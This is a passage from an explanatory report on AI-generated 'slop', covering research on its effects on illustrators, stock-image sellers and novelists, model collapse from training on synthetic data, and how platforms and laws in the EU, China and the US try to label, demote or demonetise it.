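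This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes, and so small a fall could have many causes. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, therefore used Pixiv's comic artists as a control group. NovelAI's generator changed details such as clothing from one image to the next, which spoils a comic but hardly matters in a single picture. Soon after the launch, about 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated, but only 4% of comics. Anything else that affected the whole site should have affected both groups, so in simplified form:

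effect of AI = change in illustrators' output − change in comic artists' output

The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch. Afterwards, illustrators who were already on the site posted 10.1% less relative to comic artists. The average illustrator posted about 1.6 pictures a month, so the drop amounts to roughly one picture every six months. The most productive 1% cut their output by about 15%, and those who usually linked to commercial websites cut theirs by 14.3%. The least active half posted about 7% more, perhaps because some used AI for sketches.

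Attention fell more steeply than output. Bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30%, again relative to comics. If total attention had stayed the same and AI pictures had taken a share of it proportional to their number, the fall would have been 22%. Some users may have switched from illustrations to comics, which would exaggerate the difference by raising bookmarks for comics while lowering them for illustrations. But AI also affected comics a little, which would make the estimate too low.

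Bookmarks fell most for the games and series that AI users favoured, which supports the idea that competition caused the drop. The same pattern in artists' posting was weaker and could be due to chance. Illustrators who faced the most AI competition began drawing characters from more series and used fewer of the tags that were popular on AI pictures.

Kim and colleagues' data end in March 2023, when image generators were much worse. Many of Pixiv's AI pictures may also have been made with care. In Wei and Tyson's data, the median AI picture got more views than the median human one, but at the 99th percentile, human pictures got three times as many views as AI ones. AI may therefore be a bigger threat to amateurs than to the most popular artists, even though the most productive artists cut back most.

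### Stock images and novels

Markets for pictures and books differ from social media because buyers search for what they want and pay for it. These markets are still a useful comparison because researchers can measure sales as well as attention.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a large website that sells stock images to businesses and journalists. In December 2022, the site began accepting labelled AI images, except in some categories, such as pictures containing brand names. In the categories that allowed AI images, the number of new images rose by 78% compared with the categories that didn't, while the number of sellers who didn't use AI fell by 23%. Total sales rose by 39%, but sales of images made without AI fell.

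The remaining human sellers' images improved slightly, probably because weaker sellers had left. Goldberg told Stanford's business school that he wasn't sure this was a bad thing (Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*). The study shows that AI can displace human sellers even when buyers know which images are AI-generated. It found no collapse of trust, but the site labelled AI images and reviewed submissions by hand, which most social media platforms don't do.

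Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram's detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the novels to daily sales. Novels with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of titles but 12.1% of sales. None of the 14,419 novels included a statement on whether AI had helped write them.

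Novels with no detected AI text also earned less, so the addition of poorly selling books with AI text doesn't fully explain the fall in average income per book. In seven of eight genres, novels with no detected AI text released in 2025 earned less per title around their launch than those released in 2023. In the eighth, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, earnings rose by 35%. AI text had appeared last in that genre and was least common there.

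This pattern fits dilution but doesn't prove it, because genres also go in and out of fashion. The paper's most dramatic comparison is weaker evidence. The number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold, but both increases are measured from the first quarter of 2023, when the sample was nearly empty because it excluded older books.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that authors already active before the AI boom had since released more books, while their output of non-AI books stayed stable. Human authors may therefore be earning less per book without writing fewer books. More than half of the 2025 releases in Reimers and Waldfogel's study contained AI text, a much higher share than Chakrabarty and colleagues found in their sample, which covered only fiction, started in 2023 and left out books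 that hardly anyone bought.

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, is more like a social media feed because readers don't pay for each book. Someone who borrows a dull novel loses only time, as does someone who watches a dull video. In genres with more titles on the service, the lead of human-written novels over AI ones was 8.5 percentage points of sales share smaller.

### Copied carvings, photographs and scripts

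Some makers have to compete with copies of their own work. In the summer of 2023, the British chainsaw sculptor Michael Jones posted photos and videos of a German Shepherd he had carved. Facebook pages turned his work into dozens of AI pictures with different men and dogs, according to PetaPixel's *This Same Bizarre AI Image Keeps Getting Shared on Facebook* (2023). 404 Media's *Facebook Is Being Overrun With Stolen, AI-Generated Images* reported that one version got more than a million likes.

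According to *AI Slop* (2025), an episode of the American comedy programme *Last Week Tonight*, Jones has said that carvers around the world are missing out on credit and exposure. Nobody knows how many customers he lost to the copies. The programme later commissioned him to carve a character from an AI video, but most copied artists get no such compensation.

Nature photographers have the same problem. PetaPixel's *AI is Ruining Nature Photography on Facebook* (2025) reports that Facebook pages, some with millions of followers, use AI to regenerate photographs of real animals, then post them with invented stories. Changing the pictures helps the pages avoid software that detects copyright infringement, but it also misleads viewers about what the animals look like.

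NPR's *This TikTok video is fake, but every word was taken from a real creator* (2025) describes a subtler kind of copying, in which an account used AI to remake other people's videos with the same script. This didn't appear to break TikTok's rules, as long as the account labelled realistic AI content. Viewers can see from such a label that the speaker is artificial, but they can't see who wrote the script.

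### The work of checking

Artists now sometimes have to prove that they made their own work. Willison (2024) quotes an artist with decades of practice who was upset at being accused of using AI based on a detection site's result. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) examines the "AI duidu", a wager in which people who commission digital art settle such suspicions by having the artist draw live. A successful demonstration can restore trust, but it takes time that the artist could have spent on paid work.

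AI content also gives volunteer moderators more to check. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, by Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, reports interviews with 15 moderators of Reddit communities that restrict AI content. The moderators worried about the quality of posts and about losing the human contact that people joined for. Without reliable detectors, they relied on slow and inaccurate ways of spotting AI. In a knitting group, for example, a moderator might leave up a fake picture, or insult a member by mistaking a photo of a jumper they spent weeks on for AI.

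Wikipedia's editors face the same imbalance of effort. If an article takes one minute to generate and 20 minutes to check, an hour of generating articles creates 20 hours of checking for editors. One reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". One study estimated that about 5% of new English articles in August 2024 were made with AI, though AI had probably only helped with the writing in some of them.

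In August 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets editors nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion. Ordinary deletion involves a discussion, which can leave a bad article up for a week. Typical grounds for speedy deletion include invented references and leftover chatbot phrases addressed to the user. Editors can spot these signs quickly, but a careful user can remove them.

In March 2026, the site went further and banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use them to copy-edit their own writing and to translate articles from other language editions. The ban saves editors from arguing about whether a particular AI text is good enough, but they still have to find such text.

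### New makers and handmade hits

AI also brings in people who would otherwise have made nothing. On the stock image site, the total number of active sellers rose by 88%, even as human sellers left. In the six months after NovelAI's launch, about 23,000 new illustrators who mainly used AI joined Pixiv, but so did about 109,000 who mainly worked without it, so people were still willing to learn to draw. But newcomers' gains don't compensate the people they displace, such as the Chinese actors and crews who lost work to AI dramas.

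Human-made work may also become more attractive when AI content is widespread. Sixth Tone's *Handmade* describes two Chinese productions that went viral in 2026 partly because their makers had avoided AI. *ENEMY*, a 38-minute drama in eight episodes, passed 800 million views. *Ji Shi Yi Dao*, a 90-minute film that cost about 300,000 yuan, drew more than 6.1 million likes.

Viewers praised both as *shou cuo*, literally "hand rubbing", a slang term for work made without AI. One said AI dramas all looked mass-produced, whereas she could feel these creators' own ideas in the camera work and the actors' expressions. The appeal may depend partly on the contrast with AI dramas, since viewers in 2020 would have taken real actors for granted.

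But amateur teams made both productions with their own savings and released them for free, and Sixth Tone does not report what they earned. Both were also hits, so they are weak evidence about the average handmade drama, as Xiaonan's income is about the average slop maker.

A broader comparison also favours human work. During the 2026 Spring Festival season, there were only about one-fiftieth as many live-action dramas as AI dramas, but they got 25 times as many views in total, or about 1,250 times as many per drama, according to the China Netcasting Services Association. This shows that audiences can still mostly watch live-action dramas when AI dramas far outnumber them. The gap doesn't measure viewers' preference for actors, because thousands of the AI dramas probably had almost no promotion.

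### Do AI models get worse when they learn from slop?

Companies train AI models partly on material from the web, so slop could damage the tools that produce it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate new text, trained the next model on that output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare facts and phrases tend to disappear first, because each model learns only from a sample of the previous model's output.

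The usual objection is that nobody throws away the human data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept just 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the difference for a simple statistical model. If training once on real data leaves an error of e, then after n rounds:

error if new data replaces the old = n × e

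error if new data is added to the old = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e

If each new batch of data replaces the old data, the error after 100 rounds is 100 times e. If the old data is kept, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times e, however many rounds there are, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. In experiments with language and image models, keeping the old data also prevented collapse.

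AI data can be harmful even when models avoid collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed that in similar simple models, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can eventually stop additional data from helping.

Larger experiments suggest that the kind of AI text matters. Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With plenty of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Textbook-style material that AI wrote from scratch was less useful, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. But these experiments covered only one generation of training, and their synthetic text, unlike slop, was made for training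 models.

AI models have kept improving since 2024 even as the web has filled with AI content, so model collapse has not happened in practice. Developers can filter out bad pages and keep their older collections of human work, but those collections contain nothing about new events or styles. Goldberg and Lam warn that if human sellers keep leaving, future models may have less original work to train on.

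## What have platforms and governments done, and does it work?

Most measures against AI slop depend on whether AI made a post, because software can sometimes detect that, but only viewers can judge the post's quality. YouTube's payment rules are the main exception, since they exclude poor and repetitive videos whether or not the maker used AI.

### Refusing to pay

In July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covered mass-produced videos. The company said it had never paid for such videos. The published test was mainly about variety, so a channel could earn money if the average viewer could tell that its videos differed.

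A year later, YouTube divided the rule into three categories, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). YouTube now refuses to pay for generic or repetitive content, "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, and channels on which an AI persona poses as an expert on subjects such as health, law, money or politics. A spokesperson said the rules hadn't changed. But in its published wording, YouTube now also asks for "creative, educational, or other value" in each video, so reviewers have to judge quality as well as variety.

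These rules seem to exclude a lot of successful slop. One of YouTube's examples of content that can't earn money is a channel whose characters repeatedly face the same situation with the same outcome, which sounds like Three Minutes Wisdom, where cute pets defeat wild animals. Another is a series about animals in exaggerated distress. But a series about the same characters can earn money if each episode has its own story, and YouTube explicitly allows creators to use AI to visualise characters they have invented. Garilao's clips about a kitten and his muscular father might qualify.

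Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* points out that a channel that loses payment can keep its videos online if they follow YouTube's other rules. The rule therefore reduces slop only if makers give up when the money stops. In the earlier invented example, a clip costs $1 to make and brings in $2 on average. If YouTube refused to pay for half of the successful clips, the average would fall to $1 and the profit would disappear. So a payment rule can work even if reviewers miss many offenders.

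Withholding payment for views won't deter people who make money from AI slop in other ways, such as selling supplements or courses. Most of the TikTok accounts that AI Forensics followed posted even though they didn't qualify for payment from views. Some of their owners presumably hoped to qualify later.

Makers can also start again with a new account. YouTube forbids anyone who has lost a channel or its payments from using another channel to avoid the penalty, but it can enforce this only if it recognises the owner. TikTok removed 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, according to Tubefilter (2026). Many of these probably had nothing to do with slop, but removals on this scale show how easily people can open accounts in bulk. Losing a paid channel is more of a setback, because a new one has to reach YouTube's payment thresholds from zero. YouTube can also delay payments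 by up to 90 days and reclaim money a channel earned by breaking the rules.

YouTube has closed some slop channels after journalists reported them, including seven after Sullivan's article on children's videos. Nobody outside the company seems to have measured how consistently it applies the payment rules.

Reviewers will also reject some legitimate channels. They can't watch everything, so they may look at a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and its titles and descriptions. A teacher who posts 200 grammar lessons in the same format could easily look like a mass producer. Suppose that 1% of three million paid channels are slop, and that reviewers catch 80% of those but wrongly reject 2% of the legitimate ones. They would stop paying 24,000 slop channels and about 59,000 legitimate ones. An error rate of 2% may be optimistic, since the copy-editors in Shaib and colleagues'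 study hardly agreed on which texts were slop.

Few platforms had such rules in mid-2025. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the published policies of 40 popular platforms and found that six limited payment for AI content. X has since restricted payment for AI deepfakes, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*

### Showing it to fewer people

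Snapchat has stopped recommending in Spotlight, its public video feed, videos made wholly with AI, Hutchinson reports. Lower ranking also affects makers whom payment rules miss, such as people selling supplements, because they still need viewers. But the rule covers only videos made wholly with AI, so a maker could avoid it by adding a few seconds of filmed footage. It also treats an AI film that took months to make the same as a clip that took a minute.

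By contrast, an AI label alone doesn't change how YouTube recommends a video or whether the video can earn money, according to the company's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). This policy protects people who use AI carefully and gives creators less reason to hide their use of it, but it also means that a label reduces slop only if viewers react to it.

Instagram has demoted or removed a lot of AI content, though it is hard to tell how much of that was slop. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on how platforms moderate content, requires them to submit their moderation decisions to a public database. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found in *Drowning in AI Slop* that about 9% of Instagram's entries since January 2025 concerned content Instagram had tagged as synthetic media, nearly all of which it had removed or demoted. The database doesn't show how much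 synthetic content Instagram left alone or how many posts each platform has labelled.

### Filters and report buttons

Pinterest and TikTok let users reduce the amount of AI content in their feeds. This suits content that people disagree about, because those who dislike it can see less of it without taking it away from anyone else.

But these filters hide posts for being made with AI, regardless of quality, and they miss any AI posts the platform doesn't recognise. Suppose a feed of 1,000 videos includes 200 made with AI, and the filter recognises 60% of those but wrongly hides 5% of the others. The user would still see 80 AI videos among the remaining 840, or about 10%, and would lose 40 videos made without AI. Someone who dislikes AI content may find that halving its share is well worth that loss, but the filter doesn't help people who never find the setting.

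LinkedIn lets users report comments as AI slop. Readers are well placed to judge whether a comment is worthless, so LinkedIn can reasonably treat these reports as complaints about quality. It would be a mistake to treat them as evidence that AI wrote the comments, because readers in Joos and colleagues' experiment couldn't reliably tell which LinkedIn posts AI had altered. Such reports would often be about people who had written every word themselves. Disguising AI text isn't easy either, since telling the models not to sound like AI made their changes easier to spot than just asking them to refine the post.

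Platforms are also trying to teach users to recognise AI content. TikTok has produced educational material with partners such as the Raspberry Pi Foundation, Tubefilter reports. Others have withdrawn AI features, such as an Instagram option that let people generate AI images of other users by mentioning their profiles. Hutchinson thinks some platform will eventually ban AI content, but it would still have to find that content.

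### How platforms find out that AI made a post

The simplest way for a platform to find out whether a post is AI-generated is to ask the person who posts it. Platforms also know when someone has used one of their own AI tools. For content made elsewhere, they can look for provenance metadata, data attached to a file that records how it was made. Under the C2PA standard, for example, a video generator can attach a signed record naming the tool. Anyone can check the signature, but it only proves where the file came from, not that the scene is real.

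*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) notes that metadata is easy to lose because a screenshot copies the picture without it. A watermark such as Google's SynthID doesn't depend on metadata because it is an invisible pattern in the image itself, but altering the image enough can make the watermark undetectable.

When a file has neither, a platform has to rely on detection software, which makes mistakes. In May 2026, YouTube began automatically labelling videos that its software classified as realistic AI content if their creators hadn't declared whether they used AI. Creators can remove a label they think is wrong, unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata saying that AI made all of it. Some way to remove wrong labels seems necessary, because people upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube a day, and wrongly labelling just 1% of them would mean more than 200,000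 mistakes a day. But a dishonest creator can also remove a correct label.

Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to generate realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. On 21 September 2026, they uploaded these to four platforms without declaring that AI had made them. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The table also shows each platform's rules for creators and, from a separate collection of posts, how often its AI labels were visible without opening the description.

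| Platform | What creators must label | Test uploads labelled | Labels visible at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic AI video and sound, but not images | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | Realistic content that AI made or significantly edited | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | Nothing | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | Realistic content that AI made or meaningfully altered | 5 of 8 | 82% |

Fifteen of the 17 files contained signals that free tools could detect, so most of the failures were avoidable. TikTok missed both files from OpenAI, although both had C2PA metadata. YouTube labelled a video from Luma, another generator, that had a visible watermark but no hidden signals, so its software may have recognised the video from its appearance.

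The test was small and used a single prompt, but the results were better than in an earlier test by Indicator. In Indicator's test, Instagram labelled 14% of uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube about half. The two tests used different AI tools, which could explain part of the improvement.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where they could, to see whether the signals had survived. The platforms had removed most of them, except for those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still find. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own label to the file. If someone saves an AI video from Instagram and posts it on X, X may therefore have far fewer signals to check than Instagram did. Slop makers who copy other people's clips this way remove evidence without any extra effort.

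### How many AI posts have a label?

Labels are less common on the posts people encounter than on test uploads. In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used new accounts to collect 10,722 posts from the same four platforms. Their search terms included 15 on subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and five on AI itself. Specialists then examined 500 of the posts by hand.

They used the EU's definition of a deepfake, which is broader than the everyday one. A realistic AI video of an invented flood counts even if it shows no real person. Among the 400 posts found with the 15 general terms, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the usual margin of error is 14 percentage points either way. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views, so some widely viewed ones lacked labels.

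The specialists probably missed some convincing fakes, since five posts they had judged real or unclear turned out to have an AI label. If they also missed fakes that had no label, the true share with labels could be even lower than 33%.

Labels were more common on posts found with the AI search terms, perhaps because someone who writes "madewithai" in a caption isn't trying to hide it. Labelling therefore works best on makers who are already open about using AI, and worst on deceptive slop.

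The platforms have become more active in labeling, though. In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found that creators had added all but one of the labels they found on TikTok and Instagram. By August 2026, the creators' share had fallen to about 40%. On YouTube, labels were much more common on videos uploaded after June 2026, shortly after it introduced automatic detection, but the amount of AI content may also have grown.

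Platforms are difficult to compare because they don't agree on what counts as AI content. Only nine of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues studied defined it. TikTok's definition covered anything that AI had generated or modified, while Pixiv's covered only work in which AI did all or most of the production. A drawing with an AI-generated background could be AI content on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

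### What labels do to engagement

Labels seem to reduce engagement a little. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) analysed TikTok posts after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI use, and ran eight experiments. The TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' summary, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Posts with a disclosure received 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% fewer comments and shares combined.

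In the experiments, participants thought that creators who disclosed AI use had made 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them. This may explain why engagement dropped. Concerns about quality didn't explain the drop, and a disclosure that suggested more effort made it smaller.

This may mean labels harm slop less than they harm other AI content, since an anonymous account that posts videos of betrayed cats has little of the connection with its audience that a singer has with fans who feel they know her. Even a 7% loss would not deter many slop makers. In the example above, it would reduce the average income per clip from $2 to $1.86, leaving a profit of 86 cents. Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok, but their much smaller sample could easily have missed a 7% effect.

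*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* describes two online experiments in which 325 and 371 participants viewed Instagram profiles with pictures labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen reports in *AI labels reduce social media engagement* that engagement fell most when labelled content appealed to people's emotions. If the same is true in real feeds, a label would reduce engagement with an AI video of a kitten in danger more than with an AI lecture on digestion.

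Platforms could explain more in their labels without losing further engagement. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports an experiment with 105 people. Participants found more detailed labels more transparent, but the added detail did not affect how much they engaged with the images.

Labels also affect people who use AI for small jobs. One creator in LeeYouk reported using AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout but not disclosing it, for fear that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. LeeYouk proposes a feed in which creators record which parts of an image AI changed and why, and viewers can blur those parts. Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried it, and the creators said it helped them explain their decisions precisely. But someone who posts 50 clips a week has little reason to fill in such records.

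### What labels do to belief

Some people wrongly take a label saying that AI made a picture to mean that the accompanying claim is false. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) cites research by Altay and Gilardi in which people found headlines labelled as AI-generated less credible even when they were accurate, partly because they assumed that AI had done all the work. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 3,861 British adults, in which the label made a news article seem less accurate but didn't change support for the policy the article discussed.

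In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested AI labels by asking participants to judge 24 social media posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made pictures. According to LeeYouk's summary, the labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI pictures, as intended. But they also made people doubt true claims with labelled AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire* describes another study, in which AI labels sometimes made false scientific claims more credible and correct ones less so.

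Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether labelling some posts changes how people see unlabelled ones. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, mostly about politics. Six posts had real news photographs and six had pictures that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels. The other two saw labels on three randomly chosen AI pictures, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

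The "AI-generated" label lowered a picture's rating by 0.091 points (0.27 standard deviations), and the "Misleading" label had almost the same effect. But participants who saw labels rated the unlabelled pictures 0.019 points (0.057 standard deviations) higher than the control group did. They may have assumed that unlabelled pictures were more likely to be real.

That assumption would be useful if it only made people trust real photographs, but dangerous if it also made them trust unlabelled fakes. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed the two kinds of image separately, the increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for AI pictures, and only the increase for real photographs was statistically significant. But the difference between the two increases could be due to chance, so the experiment can't rule out a real increase for fakes.

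These figures allow a rough estimate of whether partial labelling does more good than harm:

average change in belief in AI pictures = share labelled × (−0.091) + share unlabelled × 0.019

If platforms label a third of AI pictures, belief in AI pictures changes by about −0.018 on average, so people would believe them slightly less than with no labels. If platforms labelled only 17%, the loss of belief in labelled AI pictures would cancel out the gain for unlabelled ones. These estimates assume that unlabelled AI pictures gain as much as the average unlabelled picture, and that the gain doesn't grow as labels become common. Even when average belief falls, a forger who strips the metadata from a fake avoids the label and gets the extra trust.

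People can also be persuaded by content they know is AI-made. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* suggests that labels alone may not be enough, and recommends more research into alternatives such as media literacy and showing AI content to fewer people.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output. People who use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose that the content is artificial. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but under a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

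The disclosure duty doesn't apply to a lot of slop. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a deepfake must resemble something that exists or plausibly could exist, so a cat with human fingers who buys dresses for her lover probably wouldn't count as one. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the Act also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover many social media users. Someone who makes videos for a living would find it harder to claim this exemption.

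The Digital Services Act separately requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks to elections, public health and other public interests. The law lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this, but doesn't strictly require them. Guidelines for elections also recommend that platforms keep labels attached when people reshare a post. Stripping provenance data from files makes that harder once a post moves to another platform.

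China's rules are much broader. Since September 2025, they have required both a visible label and hidden metadata on all AI-generated text, images, sound and video, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues. The rules also penalise people for removing a label or labelling human work as AI. When Gao and colleagues did their research, no other country had nationwide rules that covered every kind of AI content.

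It is harder to tell how well the Chinese rules work, because there seems to be no audit of Chinese platforms like the one by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The rules may have been applied unevenly. In September 2026, a year after the general rules took effect, the regulator's new rules for micro-dramas again required makers who use AI to put a notice in every episode. The regulator would have had less reason to repeat the requirement if all of them had already been labelling their work.

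The United States has no comparable national law. President Biden's 2023 executive order promoted watermarking standards, but the Trump administration revoked it in 2025. California requires large AI providers to embed hidden disclosures in generated pictures, video and sound, and to offer users a visible one as an option. The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish non-consensual sexual deepfakes, but these are a different problem from slop.

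These labelling laws all cover disclosure but not quality, so a maker could post 50 careless clips a week and still comply by labelling each one. China has gone further, with campaigns against formulaic micro-dramas.

### Rewarding what people are glad to have seen

People make slop because it gets views, so the most direct reform would be to change how platforms choose which videos to recommend. A platform could ask a sample of users, the day after they watched a video, whether they were glad to have seen it, and use the answers in its ranking. This would measure what people want after they have had time to think.

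The earlier example had a cooking lesson that scored 0.35 and an AI kitten that scored 0.50 because more people commented on its human hands. Suppose 60% of viewers are glad the next day to have seen the lesson, and 20% are glad to have seen the kitten. The new score might be:

new score = old score + w × share of viewers glad to have seen it

If w, the weight given to the survey, is 1, the lesson scores 0.95 and the kitten 0.70. The lesson scores higher than the kitten once w is above about 0.38. The platform wouldn't need to know whether AI made either video, so makers would gain nothing by removing metadata, and a careful AI film could do as well as any other. If the platform predicted survey answers separately for each user, people who are glad to have seen the kitten could still get more kitten videos.

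A platform could not survey viewers about every video. Estimating the share of viewers who were glad to have seen one video, to within 10 percentage points, takes about 96 answers, so YouTube's daily uploads would require nearly two billion. A platform would have to survey viewers of a small number of videos and train its algorithm to predict the answers for the rest. Those predictions could be wrong for unusual videos. People may also say they were glad to have seen a documentary because it sounds better than admitting they preferred the cat videos.

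The reform could cost the platform money too. If it cut viewing by 2%, a platform that earns $50 a year from each user would lose $1 per user and need about 2% more users to make up for it. The platform might gain them if people prefer the new feed, but a rival that kept its old ranking could attract some of them first.

Changing payments is easier because a platform only has to check the channels it pays. If a review takes 15 minutes and a reviewer earns $20 an hour, checking three million channels once a year would cost $15 million, compared with the $2.6 billion estimated earlier for reviewing every AI video on TikTok. A platform could also pay for only a few videos per account each day, which would barely affect someone who films one video a week. This limit would do little against a maker with an account matrix unless the platform could tell that one person owned all the accounts.

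Refusing to pay for a video restricts speech less than hiding or removing it, because anyone can still watch it. But losing payments can silence people who depend on the income, so creators need clear reasons for the decision and a chance to appeal. Lower ranking is harder for a creator to notice or challenge than lost payments, because a video may get few views for many other reasons.

The objection is much stronger when a government decides what counts as low quality. Officials could use a law against slop to suppress political satire, or the AI presenters used to protect journalists in Venezuela. A law could avoid that by requiring platforms to give users the option of ranking by their considered preferences, without specifying which videos should do well.
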